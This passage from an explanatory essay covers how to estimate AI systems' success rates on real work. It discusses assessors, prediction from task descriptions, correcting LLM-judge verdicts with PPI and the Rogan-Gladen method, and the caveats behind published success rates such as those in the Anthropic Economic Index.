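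The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict AUC from the full distribution of risk scores, testing it each time on datasets it hadn't seen. It predicted AUC somewhat better than the spread alone did, especially for Llama. High AUCs went with scores clustered near 0 and 1 for GPT-4o-mini, but with a wide range of scores for Llama. A rule that an office learns from one model may therefore not work for the model that replaces it.

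### Good at one column, bad at the next

The last signal in the table failed because performance varied so much within each dataset. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variance in AUC for GPT-4o-mini and 13% for Llama. A user who knew that GPT-4o-mini could predict several columns of a dataset well would still have known little about whether it could predict another column.

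Some of this variation arises because some columns are hard for any method to predict. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided each AUC by the AUC of XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that they trained on labelled rows. The share of variance between datasets then rose to 53% for GPT-4o-mini and 48% for Llama.

Suppose a model's AUC is 0.90 on one column of a medical table and 0.63 on another, while XGBoost gets 0.95 and 0.66. Both of the model's AUCs are about 95% of XGBoost's, so by this measure the model predicts both columns about equally well.

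The adjusted figure suggests that models have subjects they are better at, which matters to anyone studying their abilities. It is less useful for deciding whether to rely on a model, because even the best possible prediction may not be accurate enough. Reaching XGBoost's AUC also requires labelled rows from the task in question, which the user lacks.

If someone has already graded another language model on the task, its results may be a better guide. GPT-4o-mini's AUCs on the 31 original tasks were more closely related to Llama's (R² of 0.497) than either model's were to XGBoost's.

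All of this evidence concerns yes-or-no questions about tables. The datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and the signals could work differently on private data. The models are old and were tested with one prompt format, without examples or step-by-step reasoning. The best signal needs a probability for each answer. Many companies don't provide these probabilities, and a written summary doesn't have one.

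### Training an assessor

Instead of relying on one signal, an evaluator can record many features of each case and train a model to predict from them whether the AI system will succeed. Researchers call such a model an assessor. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, define it as an estimate of

P[system π scores s on case μ]

for every possible score s. Here π is a description of the system and μ is a description of the case. If the score is simply success or failure, the assessor estimates the case-level success rate r(x), and averaging its predictions over the cases of a task gives an estimate of R(T).

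*Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work of this kind as predicting success or failure before the system has produced an output. Its examples include work on assessors (José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022) and PredictaBoard (Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

A law office could use an ordinary statistical method such as logistic regression to train an assessor on a thousand graded notice periods, with features such as the length of the lease, the quality of the scan and the number of amendments. The office might well learn from the assessor that amendments cause failures, even if nobody had suspected it.

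An assessor's predictions can be wrong on a new task because they depend on the mix of cases in its training data. Suppose the model succeeds on every unamended lease and fails on every amended one, but the office recorded only the length of each lease. In its files, 80% of long leases and 10% of short ones have amendments, so the assessor learns to predict a success rate of 20% on long leases and 90% on short ones. If a new landlord's leases are all long and unamended, the assessor predicts 20%, but the real rate is 100%.

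Tešić and colleagues note that the numbers a logistic regression learns would change if the system had been tested on a different mix of tasks. More flexible methods can also learn implausible patterns, such as success on easy and hard cases but not on those in between. P(IK), in effect an assessor built into the model it assesses, was also unreliable on tasks it had not been trained on.

The approach they favour, called a measurement layout, tries to separate what a system can do from what a case requires. People first rate the demands of each case on one or more scales. A Bayesian model then works backwards from the graded results to estimate the system's capability on each scale. With one scale, a typical formula is

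P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − demand))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Suppose the scale measures how many cross-references a reader must follow, and the results on notice periods imply a capability of 2. On leases where the demand is 1, the predicted success rate is 73%. If repair summaries have a demand of 3, the predicted rate is 27%, and the office has graded none of them.

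This gives a measurement layout a better chance of predicting results on an unfamiliar task, provided that the new task needs only capabilities that the old ones tested. Its predictions would still be wrong if success depended on something that none of the scales measured, such as knowing about a new statute. The formula also assumes that a scale means the same thing on the old and new tasks, so that following a cross-reference is equally hard whether the reader wants a date or a list of duties.

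Tešić and colleagues analysed entries to the Melting Pot contest, in which groups of AI agents play simulated games that often reward cooperation. These games are far from office work. The capability profiles predicted performance on other games in the same suite, which doesn't show that they would work on a different kind of task. High scores in the contest may not transfer, because the winning entry used a hard-coded strategy tailored to particular games, and the top entries were more likely to do well in games that didn't require cooperation.

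### Predicting a score from a description

An assessor needs features of individual cases. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tested whether a language model could predict a score from a written description of the task, before anyone had collected any cases. They gathered 2,290 published benchmark results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had a language model describe each experiment without naming the dataset or giving any results. A second model then predicted the score from the description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

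| Predictor | Average error, results from 2023–2024 | Average error, results from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average score | 21.4 points | 23.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

Of the methods that borrow outcomes from other tasks, this one has been tested best on new tasks. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 15.1 points for papers that introduced their own dataset, compared with 14.7 for papers that used an established one. The researchers also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the average.

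When the researchers first let GPT-5 search the web, about 70% of the papers that the results came from became identifiable. To prevent leaks, they replaced its search tool with one that excluded those papers. Searching then reduced the average error only slightly, to 14.0 points on the older results.

An average error of 15 points is too large for most decisions about a single task. If GPT-5 predicted that a model would get 90% of repair summaries right, an error of that size could mean the real rate was 75%. The office needs to know whether the rate is above 95%, and it couldn't determine that from this prediction. GPT-5 was more than 50% confident in 23 of its predictions for new papers. Their average error was 9.3 points, which is still too large.

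Descriptions are more useful for deciding what to test first. When Park and colleagues compared parts of the same benchmark under the same conditions, GPT-5 picked the harder part much more often than chance, especially when the actual scores were far apart. An office with ten possible uses for a model could ask for a ranking and grade outputs from the most promising ones first.

The researchers looked for the cause of each of the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy. In 34% of them, the prediction was too close to the score that random guessing would get. In another 32%, it underestimated how mistakes compound over several steps. Predictions about a repair summary could easily have the second problem. If the model has to find the repair clause, check for amendments, follow the cross-references and assign each duty, and does each step correctly 95% of the time, the whole summary is right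 only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

These predictions seem hard for people too. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions, with an average error of 19.6 points. Always predicting the average would have given an error of 21.7 points. GPT-5 did better than the students.

GPT-5's modest success fits with Ren and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o, the strongest of their four models, was the only one that could make useful predictions from a description. But GPT-5 was predicting the results of two older models that researchers had tested thousands of times. A new model has no such record, and Park and colleagues didn't test whether their method works for other families of models. They also wrote their descriptions from finished papers, which probably give more detail than an office would have about a task it has only just considered giving to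 a model.

### Long answers and sixteen examples

A repair summary can be partly right, so some evaluators prefer to score it between 0 and 1 rather than pass or fail it. Hsu and colleagues studied whether such scores can be predicted for long outputs, including summaries, translations, code and answers to medical questions. They used 11 datasets, and Llama 3.2 11B produced nearly all the outputs. Most of the scores came from automatic comparisons with a reference answer or from a judge model that was given one.

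Their main method has three steps:

1. For each question, measure the agreement between three outputs, or have the model state its confidence.
2. Take some outputs with known scores and fit a statistical model that predicts the score from that signal.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the scores of new outputs, with a 95% interval for each.

The study reports the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. With the best signal, a measure of agreement, RMSE averaged 0.17 across all tasks and scores using 16 graded examples and 0.14 using the full training sets. This was much more accurate than showing a judge model 16 graded examples and asking it to predict the score.

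The low errors are less impressive than they look, because the RMSE was also 0.17 with only four examples. Nobody can learn much about the relationship between agreement and quality from four examples, so the fitted model was probably predicting something close to the average score. If most outputs have similar scores, that is enough for a low error. Comparing the seven signals that the researchers tried gives an idea of where the signals themselves helped:

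| Output and what is scored | RMSE with the worst signal | RMSE with the best signal |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies: factual accuracy | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Function calls: correctness | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Agreement between outputs helped with biographies, where a model that makes up facts will often make up different ones each time. For summaries, which are the closest to Task B, the choice of signal made no difference. Hsu and colleagues note that the predictions for summaries had low errors but also correlated weakly with the scores, because most of the scores were close together.

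The 95% intervals were also usually too narrow. They contained the true score about 79% of the time with the best signal, and less than 20% of the time when the signal was stated confidence. The researchers attribute much of this to their statistical method. Another method gave better intervals but did worse on other measures.

The office may not need the predictor to estimate performance on the whole task. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17, averaging 16 randomly chosen ones gives the true average to within about 0.08. The office would still have to turn that average into a success rate. With a pass mark of 0.7, summaries that all score 0.8 have a success rate of 100%, while an even mixture of 0.6 and 1.0 has the same average but a success rate of 50%.

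Hsu and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each task and each kind of score, and tested it on other outputs from the same task. Their results therefore don't show whether a predictor trained on one task would work on another. An office that wanted to use the method for repair summaries would first need a lawyer to grade some of them.

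## Correcting cheap judgements with a small set of outcomes

Once a lawyer has graded some repair summaries, the office can have a judge model grade the rest. The judge can grade thousands of summaries for very little money, but it makes mistakes. The lawyer's grades show the size and direction of those mistakes, so the office can use the grades to correct the judge's pass rate.

Suppose the judge passes 86% of 2,000 summaries. A lawyer then checks 100 of them, chosen at random:

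| | Lawyer says good | Lawyer says bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Judge failed | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

With 2,000 verdicts, the judge's estimate of 86% has a sampling error of only about 1.5 points either way. But the estimate is about 12 points too high, and collecting more verdicts would not correct that error.

### Two corrections

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) adds the judge's average error to its pass rate. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Pierre Boyeau and colleagues proposed it for evaluating AI models in 2024. In the version used by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*,

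estimate = judge's pass rate on the unchecked cases + average of (outcome − verdict) on the checked cases

Outcomes and verdicts are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge wrongly failed 2 of the 100 checked summaries and wrongly passed 14, so the average of outcome minus verdict is (2 − 14) / 100 = −0.12. It passed 86% of the other 1,900, so the estimated success rate is 0.86 − 0.12 = 0.74, or 74%. Using its pass rate on all 2,000 summaries instead makes almost no difference to the estimate.

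The Rogan-Gladen correction comes from medicine. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. It uses two rates:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 72/74 = 0.973.
- **Specificity** is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails, here 12/26 = 0.462.

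The judge passes most good summaries and some bad ones, so

pass rate = R × sensitivity + (1 − R) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for R gives

R = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is (0.86 + 0.462 − 1) / (0.973 + 0.462 − 1) = 74% again.

Both corrections match the lawyer's own count because the judge happened to pass 86% of the checked summaries and 86% of the rest. If it had passed only 82% of the rest, the checked summaries would probably have been slightly better than the rest by chance, and the two corrections would have adjusted for that by different amounts.

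| Method | Standard error | Estimate if the judge passes 86% of the rest | Estimate if it passes 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's 100 grades alone | 4.4 points | 74% | 74% |
| PPI | 3.9 | 74% | 70% |
| Tuned PPI | 3.7 | 74% | 71% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.9 | 74% | 65% |

The variance of the PPI estimate is the variance of the verdicts divided by 1,900, plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by 100. The standard error is therefore the square root of 0.1204 / 1,900 + 0.1456 / 100, or 3.9 points. Without the judge, the lawyer would have to check about 127 summaries to reach this precision, so using the judge saves about 27 checks, or 18 hours at 40 minutes each.

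Tuned PPI, which researchers call PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

estimate = lawyer's rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unchecked cases − its pass rate on checked cases)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.66, at which using the judge improves the estimate about as much as 40 extra checks would.

Ordinary PPI gives a 95% interval of about 66% to 82%. In the earlier example, the estimate from the 200 outcomes that became known on their own was 90%, well above this range.

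### Which correction to use

The Rogan-Gladen correction did worse than ignoring the judge because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. For task B it is 0.43, so if the true success rate rose by 10 points, the judge's pass rate would rise by only 4.3 points. Dividing by 0.43 scales that change back up to 10 points, but it also multiplies chance variation in the pass rate by about 2.3.

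Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large random samples, PPI never has a larger variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that tuned PPI has the smallest possible variance when verdicts are pass or fail. They also tested the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, with 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as the checked sample and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate averaged 27 to 30 points wide with tuned PPI and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen. But the 41 to 49 votes alone would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46, added no useful precision.

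Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when the checked cases have a different success rate from the new ones. Suppose the office reuses its 100 checks for a new batch in which only 50% of the summaries are good, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The judge passes 75.6% of the new batch. Rogan-Gladen recovers the correct 50%, while PPI subtracts the old 12 points and gives 64%. Lee and colleagues show that this advantage holds generally, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both batches. Specificity may change if the new summaries are bad for a different reason, such as leaving out an amendment that the judge also misses.

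For a fresh random sample from the work in question, tuned PPI is the better choice.

### How much a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it judges can at best halve the number of outcomes needed. The proof assumes that:

- both outcomes and verdicts are pass or fail
- the checked cases are a simple random sample
- the estimate is right on average, whatever the judge's errors
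- the judge agrees with the true outcome at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds

The limit follows from how the judge's agreement rate and the system's success rate are counted. The agreement rate counts the good outputs that the judge passed and the bad outputs that it failed. The success rate counts all the good outputs, including those that the judge failed. If the agreement rate is no higher than the success rate, the judge must have failed at least as many good outputs as bad ones.

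Now let ρ be the correlation between verdicts and outcomes. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited verdicts, a judge can multiply the value of each check by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). For a judge that does better than guessing, the limit follows in three steps:

1. Let f be the share of outputs that the judge fails and u the share of those that are really bad. Then ρ² = f(u − (1 − R))² / ((1 − f)R(1 − R)).
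2. The judge can't catch more bad outputs than there are, so fu ≤ 1 − R. Putting the largest possible f into the formula gives ρ² ≤ (u − (1 − R)) / R, and the multiplier is at most R / (1 − u).
3. If at least half of the failed outputs are really good, u ≤ 1/2, so the multiplier is at most 2R, which can't exceed 2.

The judge in task B agrees with the lawyer on 84% of summaries, while the system succeeds on 74%, so the factor-of-two bound doesn't apply, but the general bound does. Because ρ² is 0.30, the 100 checks are worth at most about 143 checks, however many summaries the judge reads. If the judge wrongly passed only 2 of the 100 summaries and wrongly failed only 2, the bound would be about 500 checks.

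A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that using a judge will reduce the number of known outcomes needed. In the kappa example, two graders who each accepted 90% of summaries would have agreed on 82% by chance. A judge that accepts 90% at random can therefore reach that agreement rate, and even the right pass rate, without its verdicts carrying any information about which summaries are acceptable.

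In tests with models from 2024, the largest possible saving stayed below a factor of two for nearly every combination of judge and system. The exception on a 57-subject exam, where the judge's own answers served as the key, was a leading model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its single answer consistently increased the saving, but brought it above a factor of two for only one more system, and only slightly. Judges have become stronger since then, but so have the systems people want to evaluate.

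The limit need not hold if judging is easier than doing the work. A program that runs tests can grade code it couldn't write, and a judge with a reliable answer key doesn't need to be good at the task. An office can also use an expensive model to judge a cheap one. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the system. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, the bound is 2/ε. To cut the lawyer's work by a factor of ten, the judge would therefore have to make at most a fifth as many mistakes as the system.

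That standard is hard to meet when the system is good enough to use without checking. If a system gets 98% of cases right, the judge must be right more than 98% of the time to reduce the number of outcomes needed by more than half. In the earlier example, the office needed slightly over 200 outcomes to show that such a system was above 95%. With a judge no better than the system, it would still need at least 100.

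Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with human grading alone, using seven LLM judges on chatbot comparisons. The correction did not reduce the variance with any of the judges, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. It did reduce the variance with GPT-4.1-mini on an easier benchmark, so a result on one task is weak evidence about another.

### Carrying a correction to another system

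A correction based on measuring a judge's errors once may not work for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
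|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both systems | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned PPI, separate corrections | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and the true difference was well outside its 95% intervals (−49 to −19 points with Mistral Large). Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large, J was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model gave intervals about 100 points wide. Tuned PPI got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

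Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. A large difference is a good reason not to use one correction for both systems, but a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the two systems were practically tied and the judges' J values for them were compatible with being equal. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

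A judge that favours its own outputs creates the same problem. Suppose the office measures its judge's errors on summaries by another company's model, then switches to summaries by the judge model itself. The true success rate is still 74%, but the judge now catches only 20% of the bad summaries instead of 46%, so its pass rate rises to 93%. With the old correction, PPI gives 81% and Rogan-Gladen gives 90%. If the lawyer instead checks a new random sample of these summaries, both methods correct on average for the favouritism as well as the judge's other errors.

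Gemma 4 31B underrated Gemma 3 12B, an earlier member of its own family, and overrated Qwen. The office therefore can't assume that a judge always overrates models from its own family.

Correcting a presumed bias by hand can also make judgements less accurate. Judges often prefer longer answers, so an evaluator might lower those answers' scores. But in *SummEval*, a collection of summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries did tend to be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for length in that collection made the best summaries harder to identify. Similarly, a repair summary that lists every duty will be longer than one that misses some.

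### When the corrected figure is impossible

The Rogan-Gladen correction can return a rate below 0% or above 100%, which usually means that the judge's error rates are badly estimated or don't apply to the new cases. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected figures exceeded 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so sampling error doesn't explain them.

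Having too few bad outputs to learn from is a common cause of unreliable corrections. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to detect recommendations of items that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, it estimated the judge's specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. An office with a good system will often have the same problem, because 100 random checks of a system that is right 97% of the time find only about three failures.

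*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer transactions and detected about a fifth of the kinds of defect that human reviewers found. In one batch it flagged nothing, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flag rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction can't produce an estimated defect rate above zero. PPI could, if the reviewers had drawn their cases at random, because it would add the defect rate in their sample to the judge's rate of zero.

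The correction works much better with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers made similar points. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was about 0.84. The study corrected the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming its error rates were the same throughout. The confidence intervals account for chance error in the estimates of those rates, but not for differences in the rates between kinds of pairs.

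When an office can't measure a judge's error rates precisely, it may still be able to put bounds on them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes estimating the most likely success rate within such bounds. For task B, if sensitivity is 0.97 and specificity is between 0.3 and 0.6, an 86% pass rate implies a success rate between about 59% and 80%.

A judge's pass rate can also be close to correct even when its individual verdicts are unreliable, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The judge of recommendations made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which shifted the pass rate by only 4 points.

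### Consistent judges and fallible lawyers

An LLM judge can give different verdicts when it grades the same case more than once. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small models repeat each judgement 100 times and found substantial inconsistency whenever the temperature was above zero. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. Random changes weaken the correlation between verdicts and outcomes, but they don't bias the PPI estimate if the judge grades checked and unchecked cases in the same way.

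Even recent AI judges can agree only modestly with people. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences in 68% of chatbot comparisons.

Many evaluations don't report how well their raters agree. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, such as kappa. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole field.

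Neither correction can remove the lawyer's own mistakes, because both treat her grades as the truth. If she overlooks the problem in 9 of the 26 bad summaries, the office will count 83 good ones and estimate that 83% are good, whether or not it uses the judge.

Showing the lawyer the judge's verdict first makes such mistakes more likely. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards it. Suppose the lawyer accepts half of the 14 summaries that the judge wrongly passed. The estimate moves further from the truth, from 74% to 81%, yet the judge looks better because its apparent agreement with her rises from 84% to 91%. The office can avoid this by hiding the verdicts until she has finished. It can also estimate her error rate by having a second lawyer independently grade some of the same summaries.

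### Choosing which cases to check

The simplest safe method is still to draw the sample at random and grade every summary in it. Reading only the summaries that the judge marked as failures doesn't work. In task B, this would reveal the 2 summaries in every 100 that the judge wrongly failed, but none of the 14 that it wrongly passed.

As with the earlier test set, the office can check extra cases of a rare type and weight the results afterwards, provided that it knows each summary's chance of selection and gives every one some chance. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 summaries are for plain leases and 400 are for amended ones. The lawyer checks 50 of each and finds 41 and 21 good ones. The weighted rate is

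0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 42% = 74%

To use PPI with such a sample, the office weights the judge's errors in the same way. Chen and colleagues give a general formula that divides each correction by the probability of checking that case.

The office learns more about amended leases by checking more of them, but the extra checks don't necessarily improve the overall estimate. With 50 leases of each kind checked, the lawyer's weighted rate has a standard error of 4.6 points. Checking 80 plain and 20 amended leases, in proportion to their numbers, would reduce it to 4.1.

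An office may also want to choose later checks based on the results of earlier ones, for example by concentrating on whatever the judge has been getting wrong. Most PPI methods assume that selection doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer versions allow for it. Unless the office uses one of those versions, it should decide on its sampling plan before the lawyer starts checking.

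Rogan-Gladen requires only the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs, so the office can choose which cases to check by their known outcomes. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for dividing a fixed number of checks between good and bad outputs. For task B, checking 50 good and 50 bad summaries would cut the standard error from 6.9 points to 6.0, which is still larger than the standard error from the lawyer's 100 random grades. Ordinary PPI assumes the checked cases are typical, so with these 100 it would estimate 60% instead of 74%.

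To choose cases this way, the office must already know which summaries are good and which are bad, perhaps from old files. It could also make bad summaries by deleting a duty from good ones, but it would then have to assume that the judge spots deleted duties as often as it spots the system's own omissions.

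## Checking published success rates for AI in use

Correcting a judge's errors requires known outcomes from the work being judged. Readers of a published success rate usually have none, so they have to work out what the rate measures from the study's methods. Two large 2026 studies give success rates for everyday tasks. In one, Claude assessed records of its own use. In the other, people with experience of each occupation assessed AI answers to sample tasks. A third study tested how closely judge models' assessments match those people's assessments.

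### Claude's verdicts on its own work

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also uses a million transcripts from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The records date from 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude matched them to tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and answered questions about each record, including whether Claude had completed the task successfully.

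By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of the Claude.ai conversations and 49% of the API records. On Claude.ai, the rate was 78% for help with everyday personal tasks and 61% for software development. Only 46% of the Claude.ai conversations were for work, so the 67% largely reflects coursework and personal use.

Appel and colleagues suggest that chat may do better because users can clarify a request and correct mistakes. The records also differ, since a chat record covers a whole conversation while an API record covers one request and its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. Some API responses may therefore only have looked unfinished.

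Success rates fell as tasks got longer. Claude estimated task length as the time a person would need to do the task alone. In the API data, the success rate was around 60% for tasks of under an hour and roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai the rate fell much more slowly, and the line would reach 50% at about 19 hours if extended. Small errors in judging success would change that estimate a lot. If the line passes through the averages (67% at 3.1 hours), it falls by only about one point per hour, so if the judge overstated success by five points, the crossing would move by about five hours.

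The success rates also lowered an economic forecast. Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. Appel and colleagues multiplied the time saved on each task by its success rate, which cut the estimate to 1.2 points using the Claude.ai data and 1.0 using the API data. The adjustment treats a failed attempt as saving no time, but doesn't subtract the time someone spent on the attempt or on discovering that it had failed.

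### What the transcripts leave out

With a million records, the sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points either way. The judge's errors could be far larger, and there is little evidence about them. For Claude.ai, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations in which the user had sent feedback, because they had permission to read those. For the API, they used internal and synthetic data. They describe the measures as directionally accurate and warn against treating any of them as exact. Their account of the validation doesn't include the number of transcripts or an error rate for the success measure.

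People who send feedback are probably unusually pleased or unusually annoyed, so even a known error rate on their conversations might not apply to the rest. Without a known error rate, the true success rate could be well above or below 67%. If Claude correctly classifies 95% of real successes but only 60% of real failures, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a true rate of 49%. If it correctly classifies 80% of successes and 90% of failures, the true rate is 81%.

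Better judging would solve only part of the problem, because a transcript usually can't show what happened after the conversation, such as whether the code ran on the user's computer or whether a client found a mistake a month later. Suppose a lawyer pastes in a lease without its amendment and asks for the notice period. Claude quotes the right clause from the lease and the lawyer says thank you. Any judge reading the exchange would call it a success, even if the amendment changed the notice period. A user who leaves satisfied can also look the same in the transcript as one who has given up.

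Users also chose which tasks to give Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the success rate will be higher than it would be on everything they might ask. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not raise the rate, because users may respond with harder work.

### What changed in the later reports

Anthropic (2026) used the same success measure in its March report, on data from 5 to 12 February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 points after further controls for the model, type of use and country. A success rate may therefore depend partly on who is using the system. The long-term users may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have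 stopped using Claude before the study.

The mix of work had also changed since November. On Claude.ai, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. As with the amended leases, such a change can move the average even if Claude does as well as before at each kind of task.

In the API data, a growing share of records came from Claude Code, a coding agent that splits a job into many small requests. Each request counts as a separate task, so the success rate describes single steps rather than whole jobs. One bad step can ruin a job, although an agent can often repair its own mistakes.

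In June, Anthropic (2026) made further changes, including a new classifier that labels the output of each conversation and separate figures for chat and for its Cowork product. Anyone comparing rates between reports needs to check that the method stayed the same.

### What experienced workers would accept

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge language models' answers. They kept the O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote self-contained examples of each task, of about 150 words each. The researchers had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answer them in at most 700 words.

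The judges were US residents on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each had to report at least six months of experience in the occupation. A judge confirmed that an example was realistic and then rated five answers, without being told that AI had written them. Judges rated how a manager would view each answer on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient without edits, 8 meant it matched the work of an average worker, and 9 meant it was better than that.

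The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks, while the first version from Mertens and colleagues covered just over 3,000 tasks. In the July version, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8 and 27.0% scored 9. The success rate quoted for the same answers could therefore be 60% or 27%, depending on whether success means a score of at least 7 or a score of 9.

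The 60% success rate is an average over models of different ages and sizes. For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues estimate that the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Rates also varied by occupation, from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

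Tasks that took ten times as long had an acceptance rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. METR's data on software and research tasks imply a much steeper fall, of about 26 points from the same 60% starting rate. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason may be that the kinds of work differ, and show that errors in the estimated task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap.

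Rating errors would also flatten the curve, because the measured fall is the true fall multiplied by Youden's J. To turn a 26-point fall into a 6.6-point one, J would have to be about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.43 of the office's judge. Rating errors could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### When a rating is an outcome

A worker's rating counts as an outcome if success means that an experienced worker thinks a manager would accept the answer. If success means that the answer is correct, or that a real manager accepted it, the rating is only evidence and can be wrong.

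A lawyer's grades for repair summaries are stronger evidence than the survey ratings because she compares each summary with the full lease. Survey participants saw only a short description and an answer that might sound authoritative. The researchers dropped participants who said they lacked the information to judge, but people don't always know when they have missed something. The quality checks removed about 43% of the data first collected, which the researchers then replaced. These checks protect against careless raters much more than against careful raters who make the same mistake.

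The survey also included no answers written by people, so it has no human score to compare with the AI's 60%. In METR's study, software maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged. If the survey's raters are similarly strict, ordinary workers might also score close to 60%.

Even so, these ratings are much closer to outcomes than Claude's judgments of its own transcripts. The raters had some experience of the work and played no part in producing the answers. But only one person rated each answer, so a rating may reflect that person's taste.

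### From 3% to 98% on the same answers

The ratings make it possible to test judge models at scale. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026), who also worked on the survey, used a snapshot of 45,796 ratings. They set aside 4,501 for testing, from tasks and workers that appeared nowhere else in the data. They compared these test ratings with the scores of 33 judge configurations from six model families. The configurations differed in the model, the prompt, the number of examples, any extra training, and whether the judge saw the answers one at a time or together.

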